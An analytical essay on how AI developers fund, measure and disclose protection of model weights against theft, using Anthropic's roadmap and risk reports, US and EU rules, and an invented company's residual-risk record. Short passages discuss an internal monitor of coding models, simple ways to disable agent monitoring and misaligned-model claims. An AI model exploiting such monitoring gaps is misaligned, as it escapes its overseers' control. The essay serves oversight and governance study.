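### What Anthropic's roadmap reveals

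Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals with dates, is the closest thing to a public list of funded security projects. The company withholds some details from the public version but gives the full version to its board and full-time employees.

In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the resources for a broad programme of basic improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. This follows RAND's advice to finish the lower levels first. It is also good evidence that the moonshot research didn't have enough money and staff of its own, even at one of the richest AI companies.

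By October, Anthropic said it had broadly completed the first phase. It had built prototypes of its main research systems as they would look under extreme security, and had run work on them to measure the lost productivity. It had prioritised "other work" over physical security of the same standard. It then added goals for the physical security of its data centres, which matters more as the company builds its own.

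Anthropic's security improvements may come too late for the models that need them. The company thinks it is plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that automate AI research. But it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of its broad security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. That doubt matters most for SL5, since SL4 doesn't require complete isolation.

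If such a model arrived in early 2027, Anthropic would probably have to delay using it or run it with less protection than the company recommends. Early 2027 is the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible, and it expects to have met most of its goals by the time it has such a model, but the plan leaves little room for another slipped deadline.

This evidence suggests that Anthropic has funded a defence against most OC3 attackers from outside the company and has begun to pay for parts of SL4. Anthropic describes its weights as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but warns that it can't guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers. OpenAI has spent a lot, but outsiders can't infer a security level from the spending because the company hasn't named the attackers it wants to stop. For the other companies, policies and grades are too little evidence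 for even a rough estimate.

### What breaches reveal about spending

Breaches can reveal which defences a company has neglected. According to The Next Web, the contractors who misused an access key to Anthropic's models took no weights or customer data and didn't get into the company's core networks. Anthropic acted quickly once an outside tip revealed the access, but by then it had been open for several weeks. The company evidently had people ready to respond, but its monitoring of vendors was much weaker.

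Two other cases also involved outside organisations. The friendly hackers who entered Anthropic's Slack workspace in October used flaws in third-party software, and the July incidents took place in a third party's test environment. The three cases are consistent with the idea that security around suppliers gets less money than security at headquarters, although SL3 covers both. But three cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since companies choose much of what they disclose.

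A control that a company has paid for can still fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not theft, but anyone who had treated those filters as proof of the achieved level would have been wrong for most of a year.

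### Why defences fall behind

The commercial reasons for underfunding security are that companies compete with each other and bear only part of the harm from a breach. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system to use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the backdoor.

Competition also makes losing research time more damaging. A bank that takes an extra month to secure a new system will probably keep its customers, whereas an AI company that loses a month of training may release its model after a rival has released a better one. OpenAI accepted such a delay after a public incident, but a security team will find it much harder to justify one before anything has gone wrong.

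Funding the defence is harder still if nobody can tell how dangerous the model is. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't confidently claim they are safe, but the results don't prove they are dangerous either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company with less money or less caution could use the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

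Growth can also lower a company's funded level, even if its budget isn't cut. Anthropic found that its usual access controls could no longer keep up with how quickly it was adding infrastructure and how many internal AI agents it was running. Each new cluster or automated account gives attackers another target, so a security team that stays the same size has more to protect.

A larger budget would help with all of these causes, but some of the missing defences can't be bought today. Nevo wrote in 2025 that if national security came to depend on protecting AI systems from states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it. No existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top state's priority operations. The American government also has anti-tampering technology for hardware, some of which it has chosen not to share. A company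 may therefore have a gap at the top levels however much it is willing to spend.

### Does acting alone excuse a gap?

Anthropic used this last problem to explain why it gave up firm commitments at the higher levels. In February 2026, it said that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It gave the example of RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic added that it could have defined its higher levels loosely to make them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

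RAND's judgement supports this argument well at SL5 but much less well at SL4, the level Anthropic recommends for its most dangerous future models. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, and a company can buy or build many of the controls itself. Some are harder to get, such as mature confidential computing and a test by people who know a state's best techniques. A company that says it can't reach SL4 alone should therefore identify the controls it can't obtain at any price. Anthropic has listed the controls it needs for extreme security, and that list could be a starting point, but the company doesn't appear to have published it.

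The objection to Anthropic's argument is that it excuses training a model that nobody can protect from OC5 attackers. A developer can still decide not to train such a model. To justify training it, the developer must also argue that competitors will soon have a similar model, and the difficulty of reaching SL5 is no evidence of that.

Recent events also support the critics. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

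The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests they can do more alone than the argument implies. OpenAI held back a large training run until it had new security requirements in place, and in November Anthropic put off its next pre-training run. Neither waited for every competitor to do the same. These delays suggest that a company could make its next training run conditional on a particular improvement, such as a successful test of its insider controls. They don't prove that it could wait for an SL4 defence, because they lasted weeks and SL4 could take years.

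On balance, Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise SL5. But it does not justify training a model that warrants protection against OC4 unless Anthropic can also say which SL4 controls are missing and why training can't wait for them.

### What governments could provide

Most of the government help under discussion has only been proposed. Nevo wants a national programme in which the National Security Agency shares techniques for auditing AI companies' software, and the defence research agency DARPA develops ways to replace the insecure parts of that software. The government would also license or release some of its anti-tampering technology and develop ways to screen AI companies' staff. Nevo cites the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for the screening. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances so that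 key employees could read it.

*AI Security Priorities* consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Deterrence reduces the number of attacks rather than the chance that each one succeeds. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of success, cutting ten independent attacks to five would lower the chance of at least one theft from about 40 per cent to 23 per cent. A company can't deter states alone because it can't threaten them with sanctions or retaliation.

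The same experts ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second, and joint public and private investment in security sixth. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations. This is a reason for some caution about the agenda's proposals for more testing and auditing, but not about deterrence, which Irregular can't sell.

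Governments are already involved in other ways. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous cyber abilities, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra. These tests help to set the attacker level a model's security should be designed for, but they don't check whether anyone could steal the model. In June 2026 the US government cited national security in barring Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, then lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV. The ban is some evidence that officials thought the model warranted strong protection, but it restricted who could use Mythos and did nothing to protect the weights from theft.

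Independent evaluators working inside the companies could provide better evidence about funding. Anthropic has committed to hosting such evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support their access and protect their independence. If the evaluators could examine security contracts and staffing as well as models, they could confirm which attacker level a company has funded defences against without revealing those defences to attackers.

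## How should the remaining risk be written down?

An evaluator can confirm a company's funded level only if somebody has written it down, along with what the money doesn't cover. That shortfall leaves a residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the existing defences in place. Pennard's residual risk is large because its research model warrants protection against OC4, but the board has funded a defence only against OC3.

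A useful record of the remaining risk fits on a page or two. Most of its items are obvious, but companies often leave them out, and each omission makes the defence sound better than it is.

| Item | What the company writes | Evasion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The model and every copy, including those at cloud providers, suppliers and customers | Describing the best-defended copy as if it were the only one |
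| Four levels | Warranted, stated, funded and achieved, side by side | Quoting a target as though it were a defence |
| Excluded attackers | Who they are, and why the company leaves them out | "Out of scope" standing in for "not defended" |
| Open routes | Ways in that the present defences probably wouldn't stop | "Defence in depth", which almost any company can claim |
| Evidence and confidence | Who tested what, when and with what resources, and how sure the company is | Citing a certificate, or the lack of known thefts |
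| Interim measures | What is already in force, and since when | "We are working on it" |
| Acceptance | One named person who can stop the project | "The company has accepted the risk" |
| Expiry date | When the decision lapses, and what happens then | A temporary exception that quietly becomes permanent |
| Review triggers | Events that reopen the decision early | Waiting for the next scheduled review while the model gets more dangerous |

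The phrase "out of scope" causes the most trouble because it has two meanings. Pennard leaves OC5 out of its plans for the research model because its analysts put the chance of such an operation at 1 per cent, below the board's limit. It has no defence against OC4 because it hasn't paid for one. If the record called both attackers "out of scope", a reader couldn't tell which was left out because of a judgement about the threat and which for lack of money. The record should call OC5 "excluded" and OC4 "not defended". In doubtful cases, the company can ask whether it would defend against the attacker if the defence were free. If it would, the record should call the attacker "not defended".

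The list of copies can also settle disputes about whether a company has kept its security commitments. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a company's weights are no safer than the data centres of the firms that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. The essay argues that this included teams at the hosting companies, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them. Anthropic's deputy head of information security responded with a note, but outsiders still can't tell who is right. A record listing the level achieved at each host would have answered the question.

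The person who accepts the risk needs the power to spend money or stop work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, puts the allocation of resources directly after the definition of responsibilities, and the two belong together. If Pennard's security chief signs but can't halt a training run, the signature only establishes who gets the blame. An expiry date also needs a consequence, or it is just a reminder.

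### Four established instruments

Other fields have recorded leftover risks for decades, and their documents cover most of these items between them.

**A risk register** is a table with one row per risk. NIST's template, in its 2020 guidance IR 8286, has columns for likelihood, impact, planned response, cost, owner and status. A register helps a company keep track of its risks, but it has little room for detail. Many companies rank risks by multiplying a 1-to-5 score for likelihood by another for impact. A theft of weights that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact gets 10, so it ranks below lost laptops that score 5 and 3 and get 15. Pennard should give the research model a row in its register, with a link to the full record.

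**An authorisation decision** is how the US government decides whether to run a computer system. Under NIST's SP 800-37, assessors test the controls and report what failed. A senior official then reads the security plan, the test results and the plan of action and milestones, and either accepts the risk in writing or refuses. The official can attach conditions and an end date. The plan of action and milestones lists the tasks for fixing the weaknesses, the resources they need and the dates for finishing them. It is the best existing tool for recording a funded level, because a task with a date but no resources is easy to spot.

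ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires the owner of each risk to approve the plan for treating it and to accept what remains. The company must also justify leaving out any control in the standard's annex. But the company sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, so a certificate is evidence that the right people signed off on the remaining risk, which may still be large.

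**A safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Pennard's main claim might be that its defences are likely to stop OC3 operations. Pennard would support it with a claim for each route of attack, such as hacking, bribery and suppliers, and the test results for each. If nobody has tested the defence against bribery, the gap is visible and the main claim fails.

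The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure for misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. It sets out eight numbered claims, so critics can point to the one they reject. For instance, thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the claim that the company would probably limit the harm from widespread misalignment it didn't know about, since a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it hasn't detected. Weight security has no numbered claim of its own, so the report's position on it is harder to challenge.

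Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company that announces SL3 before writing the safety case for it risks making the same mistake.

Pennard can use all four. The safety case supports the achieved level, the plan of action supports the funded level, the authorisation supplies the signature and the end date, and the register keeps the board aware of the risk.

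### May a company accept a risk to the public?

These instruments assume that whoever signs them is entitled to accept the risk. Pennard's chief executive is entitled to accept the risk of Pennard's own losses, but most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people who have never heard of the company.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an SL4 defence would cut the chance that an OC4 operation succeeds from 40 to 10 per cent. Pennard's analysts put the chance of such an operation at 25 per cent a year, so the defence would lower the yearly chance of theft by 7.5 percentage points. If a theft would cost Pennard $300 million, the defence would save it an average of $22.5 million a year, or $67.5 million over three years. That is less than the $76 million Pennard still needs for SL4. But if the same theft would cost everyone else $5 billion, the defence would also save them an average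 of $375 million a year. A chief executive who counted only the company's losses would therefore reject a defence worth many times its price.

NIST's procedure partly deals with this by requiring the official who authorises a government system to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation, and by reserving the role for government staff. If a company copies the procedure, the person who signs won't have a government official's accountability to the public.

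Airlines and chemical plants put the public at risk without asking each person for consent, but governments set limits for those industries, inspect them and can shut them down, so the public has at least an indirect say. No comparable limit seems to exist for the chance that a company loses its model weights. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, that developers should "answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results".

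Until such an agency exists, the decision stays inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, version 3.4 of the policy also requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. These approvals are a useful check, but they aren't public consent.

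A company may decide to run a risk that the law allows, but it can't accept that risk on the public's behalf. Its record should say that a named person "decided to proceed" and state whether anyone outside the company with the power to object has seen the evidence. The argument for letting the company decide alone is weakest for model weights, because nobody can take back a stolen copy when the company's acceptance of the risk expires.

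### What the rules require

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to requiring companies to state an attacker level. Each signatory's security goal must name the threat actors it covers, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. But signatories give their full framework to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so customers may never see the goal.

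California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, but not to specify a level or type of attacker. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. A company that claims to have already reached a security level it is only aiming for could therefore have a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

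The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Under SB 53, however, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence agency quietly copied a model, the company might never have to report it under that law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident.

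Investors may also sue a company that sells shares if it describes a known security problem as hypothetical. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over warnings that treated a security problem as hypothetical when the company allegedly knew it had one. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that states or insiders could gain unauthorised access to information about its models, as CBS News reported. The word "could" is fair for an event that hasn't happened, but it would be less fair for a weakness the company already knows about.

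None of these rules makes a developer publish its warranted or achieved level. Misleading claims are risky, but silence is mostly legal.

### How Anthropic reports on weight theft

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest public equivalent to the record described here. The company's policy calls for one every three to six months, covering the defences in place, how effective they are, and "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The company also has to report any significant departure from the practices it described last time. These are good rules, and the short cycle serves much the same purpose as an expiry date.

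In its February 2026 report, Anthropic is unusually frank about the attackers it leaves out. It keeps the exclusions from version 2.2 of its policy, but explains that stopping sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic thus acknowledges that its models are not defended against these attackers, rather than only calling them out of scope. It was less candid in May 2025, when it argued that its models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders.

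There is much less evidence that the controls work. The appendix on weight security describes ten of them, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee and hourly logins for privileged accounts, but gives no test results for any. The same report gives detailed figures for a different safeguard, an AI monitor that checks what Anthropic's coding models do inside the company. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. It ran on at least a tenth of the code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees, and produced about 10,000 alerts a week, though a researcher read only about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic also admits that staff often approve the models' commands without much care. If it can publish this much about one safeguard, it could probably publish who tested its weight security, how strong the attackers were and whether they got in.

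According to the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the February exclusions in the August report and added that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because new computing sites at different providers create more places to attack, models are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes easier ways of extracting a model's abilities. The forecast is useful, but theft still isn't one of the four threats that the report rates, so it doesn't get its own risk level.

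Redactions make the controls harder to assess. In the February appendix, Anthropic redacted a note on approval by a second employee. By August, according to the same blog, it had redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without revealing which six. A reader who sees "network segmentation" on the list can't tell whether it covers the whole company or comes with a serious exception. In February, Anthropic also withheld an entire appendix, including its title, for public safety reasons.

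### What outside reviewers add

Reviewers can read the redacted parts of a risk report and tell the public whether they change the overall assessment. In one of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic promised to ask every internal and external reviewer whether its redactions were appropriate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version. They also had an unpublished document with an internal review, monitoring results and details of a staff survey. Reviews can also improve the public report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise it along the lines anticipated in the updated review.

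The strength of a review as evidence depends heavily on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the public might never hear of a review that Anthropic had blocked. METR expects different terms in future.

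Neither METR review assesses the risk of weight theft, and Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and significant redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, but according to The Next Web it had not requested one of the August report. Under the policy, reviewers should also have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities. Such reviewers may know little about bribery, locks or network security, so a review of weight theft would need different specialists. The policy allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers.

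An outside reviewer can make it much harder for the company to accept a risk it has described wrongly, but neither the reviewer nor the company can accept the risk on the public's behalf.

### Candour and secrecy

A complete record of weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. If 200 people could read it, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. With 15 readers it would be about 1.5 per cent. Pennard should guard the full record about as carefully as the weights and write two shorter versions for everyone else.

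| Item | Full record, for those who decide | Restricted record, for reviewers | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Every location | Every location they need to inspect | Whether other organisations hold copies |
| Levels | All four, with the reasoning | All four, with the reasoning | Warranted and achieved beside any other level it mentions |
| Attackers left out | Named groups and intelligence about them | Categories and reasons | Categories, marked "excluded" or "not defended" |
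| Open routes | Exact weaknesses | Their nature and seriousness, without instructions for using them | Broad types, such as staff or suppliers |
| Evidence | Full test reports | Full test reports, read on site if necessary | Who tested, the attacker's strength, the date and the result |
| Interim measures | Every measure and exception | Every measure and exception | A general description |
| Decision | Name, reasons and any dissent | The same | Name or job title |
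| Dates | For every control | For every control | Expiry date, and a rough date for the next level |

An omission is acceptable if reading the full record would not force readers to lower their estimate of the defence. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI agents but withheld what they are. That omission is acceptable because readers can already lower their estimate, and it keeps a misbehaving model from looking up the methods. Hiding the six caveats is not acceptable unless Anthropic has already allowed for them in its claims about its overall security and tells readers so.

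If Pennard keeps its achieved level from the public to avoid attracting thieves, it can't advertise its OC3 programme while hiding the OC2 result. The argument for secrecy is weaker against intelligence agencies, which can probe the defences themselves and are unlikely to rely on a company's website.

Readers of the August report have to trust that Anthropic hasn't hidden the worst. thezvi regarded the report as moderately good news, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The report also leaves out the details of one incident, and The Next Web lists those details among the things that would settle the remaining doubts. Claude assessed the incident, but it can't replace an outside reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

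### Pennard's statement

Pennard's board approves the following page for its own use. The dates, names and test results are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Residual risk of theft: research model | |
|---|---|
| Asset | Final weights on one isolated network. Late snapshots on the training cluster until Pennard no longer needs them to resume the run. Staff have deleted the compressed copy. No supplier or customer has a copy. |
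| Warranted level | OC4. Analysts put the chance of an OC4 operation within a year at 25%. The board's limit for uncovered attacks is 2%. |
| Stated level | OC3, as a target for December 2027. Pennard makes no claim to stop OC4. |
| Funded level | OC3, due December 2027. SL4 still needs $76 million. |
| Achieved level | OC2, with low confidence. |
| Evidence | In October 2026 an outside tester with $10,000 and four weeks did not reach the weights. Nobody has tested the defences against a gang, an insider or a state. |
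| Not defended | OC4 operations. Also OC3 operations, including theft by staff with access, until the new controls pass their tests. |
| Excluded | OC5. Analysts put the chance at 1%, because two larger companies have better models. A small error would change this. |
| Open routes | Bribery of or pressure on the 15 people with access; unknown software flaws; tampered hardware; the remaining snapshots. |
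| Interim measures | Since November 2026: isolated network, 15 users, model on only for approved experiments. No new training round until a red team has tested the SL3 controls. |
| Decision | Helen Marsh, chief executive, decided on 1 December 2026 to keep the model running on these terms. The security chief recommended funding SL4 in full. No outside body has approved the decision. |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027. If nobody renews the decision, staff switch the model off and destroy the working copies. |
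| Earlier review | An attempted theft, pressure on staff, a new dangerous ability, a lead over competitors, a planned training round, or a delay or overrun in SL3. |

The entry for the warranted level should worry the board most, because a 25 per cent chance of an attack that Pennard can't claim to stop is more than twelve times the board's limit. A director who reads it may well ask why the model is running at all, and Marsh will have to defend her decision on its merits.

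Pennard's marketing team drafts a friendlier version for customers:

> Pennard's security programme follows RAND's leading framework for protecting AI models. Our research model runs on an isolated network, and we are investing $60 million in defences against criminal and state-sponsored attackers. Independent experts tested our security this autumn and failed to reach the weights. None of our models has ever been stolen. Exceptional attacks by top-tier states are out of scope. Our leadership has reviewed and accepted the remaining risk.

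Almost every sentence is literally defensible, but a customer would probably conclude that Pennard can stop OC4 today.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "follows RAND's leading framework" | Gives no level. A company at SL1 could write the same. |
| "runs on an isolated network" | Presents an interim measure as a finished defence and leaves out the snapshots. |
| "investing $60 million in defences against … state-sponsored attackers" | Only $20 million goes towards SL4, which still needs $76 million. |
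| "Independent experts tested our security" | Hides that the test imitated one person with $10,000. |
| "None of our models has ever been stolen" | Pennard knows only that it hasn't detected a theft. |
| "Exceptional attacks by top-tier states are out of scope" | True of OC5, but it implies that Pennard can stop ordinary state operations. |
| "Our leadership has … accepted the remaining risk" | Names nobody, gives no end date, and treats a risk to the public as the company's to accept. |

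A lawyer could also ask whether the draft is a misleading statement under SB 53. Removing the false impression doesn't require Pennard to reveal a single weakness that a thief could use. It could publish this instead:

> Our research model warrants protection against OC4 operations, which we do not have. Our tests so far support a claim of defence against OC2 only. We have funded a defence against OC3, including insiders, and expect to complete it by the end of 2027. We have not yet funded a full defence against OC4.
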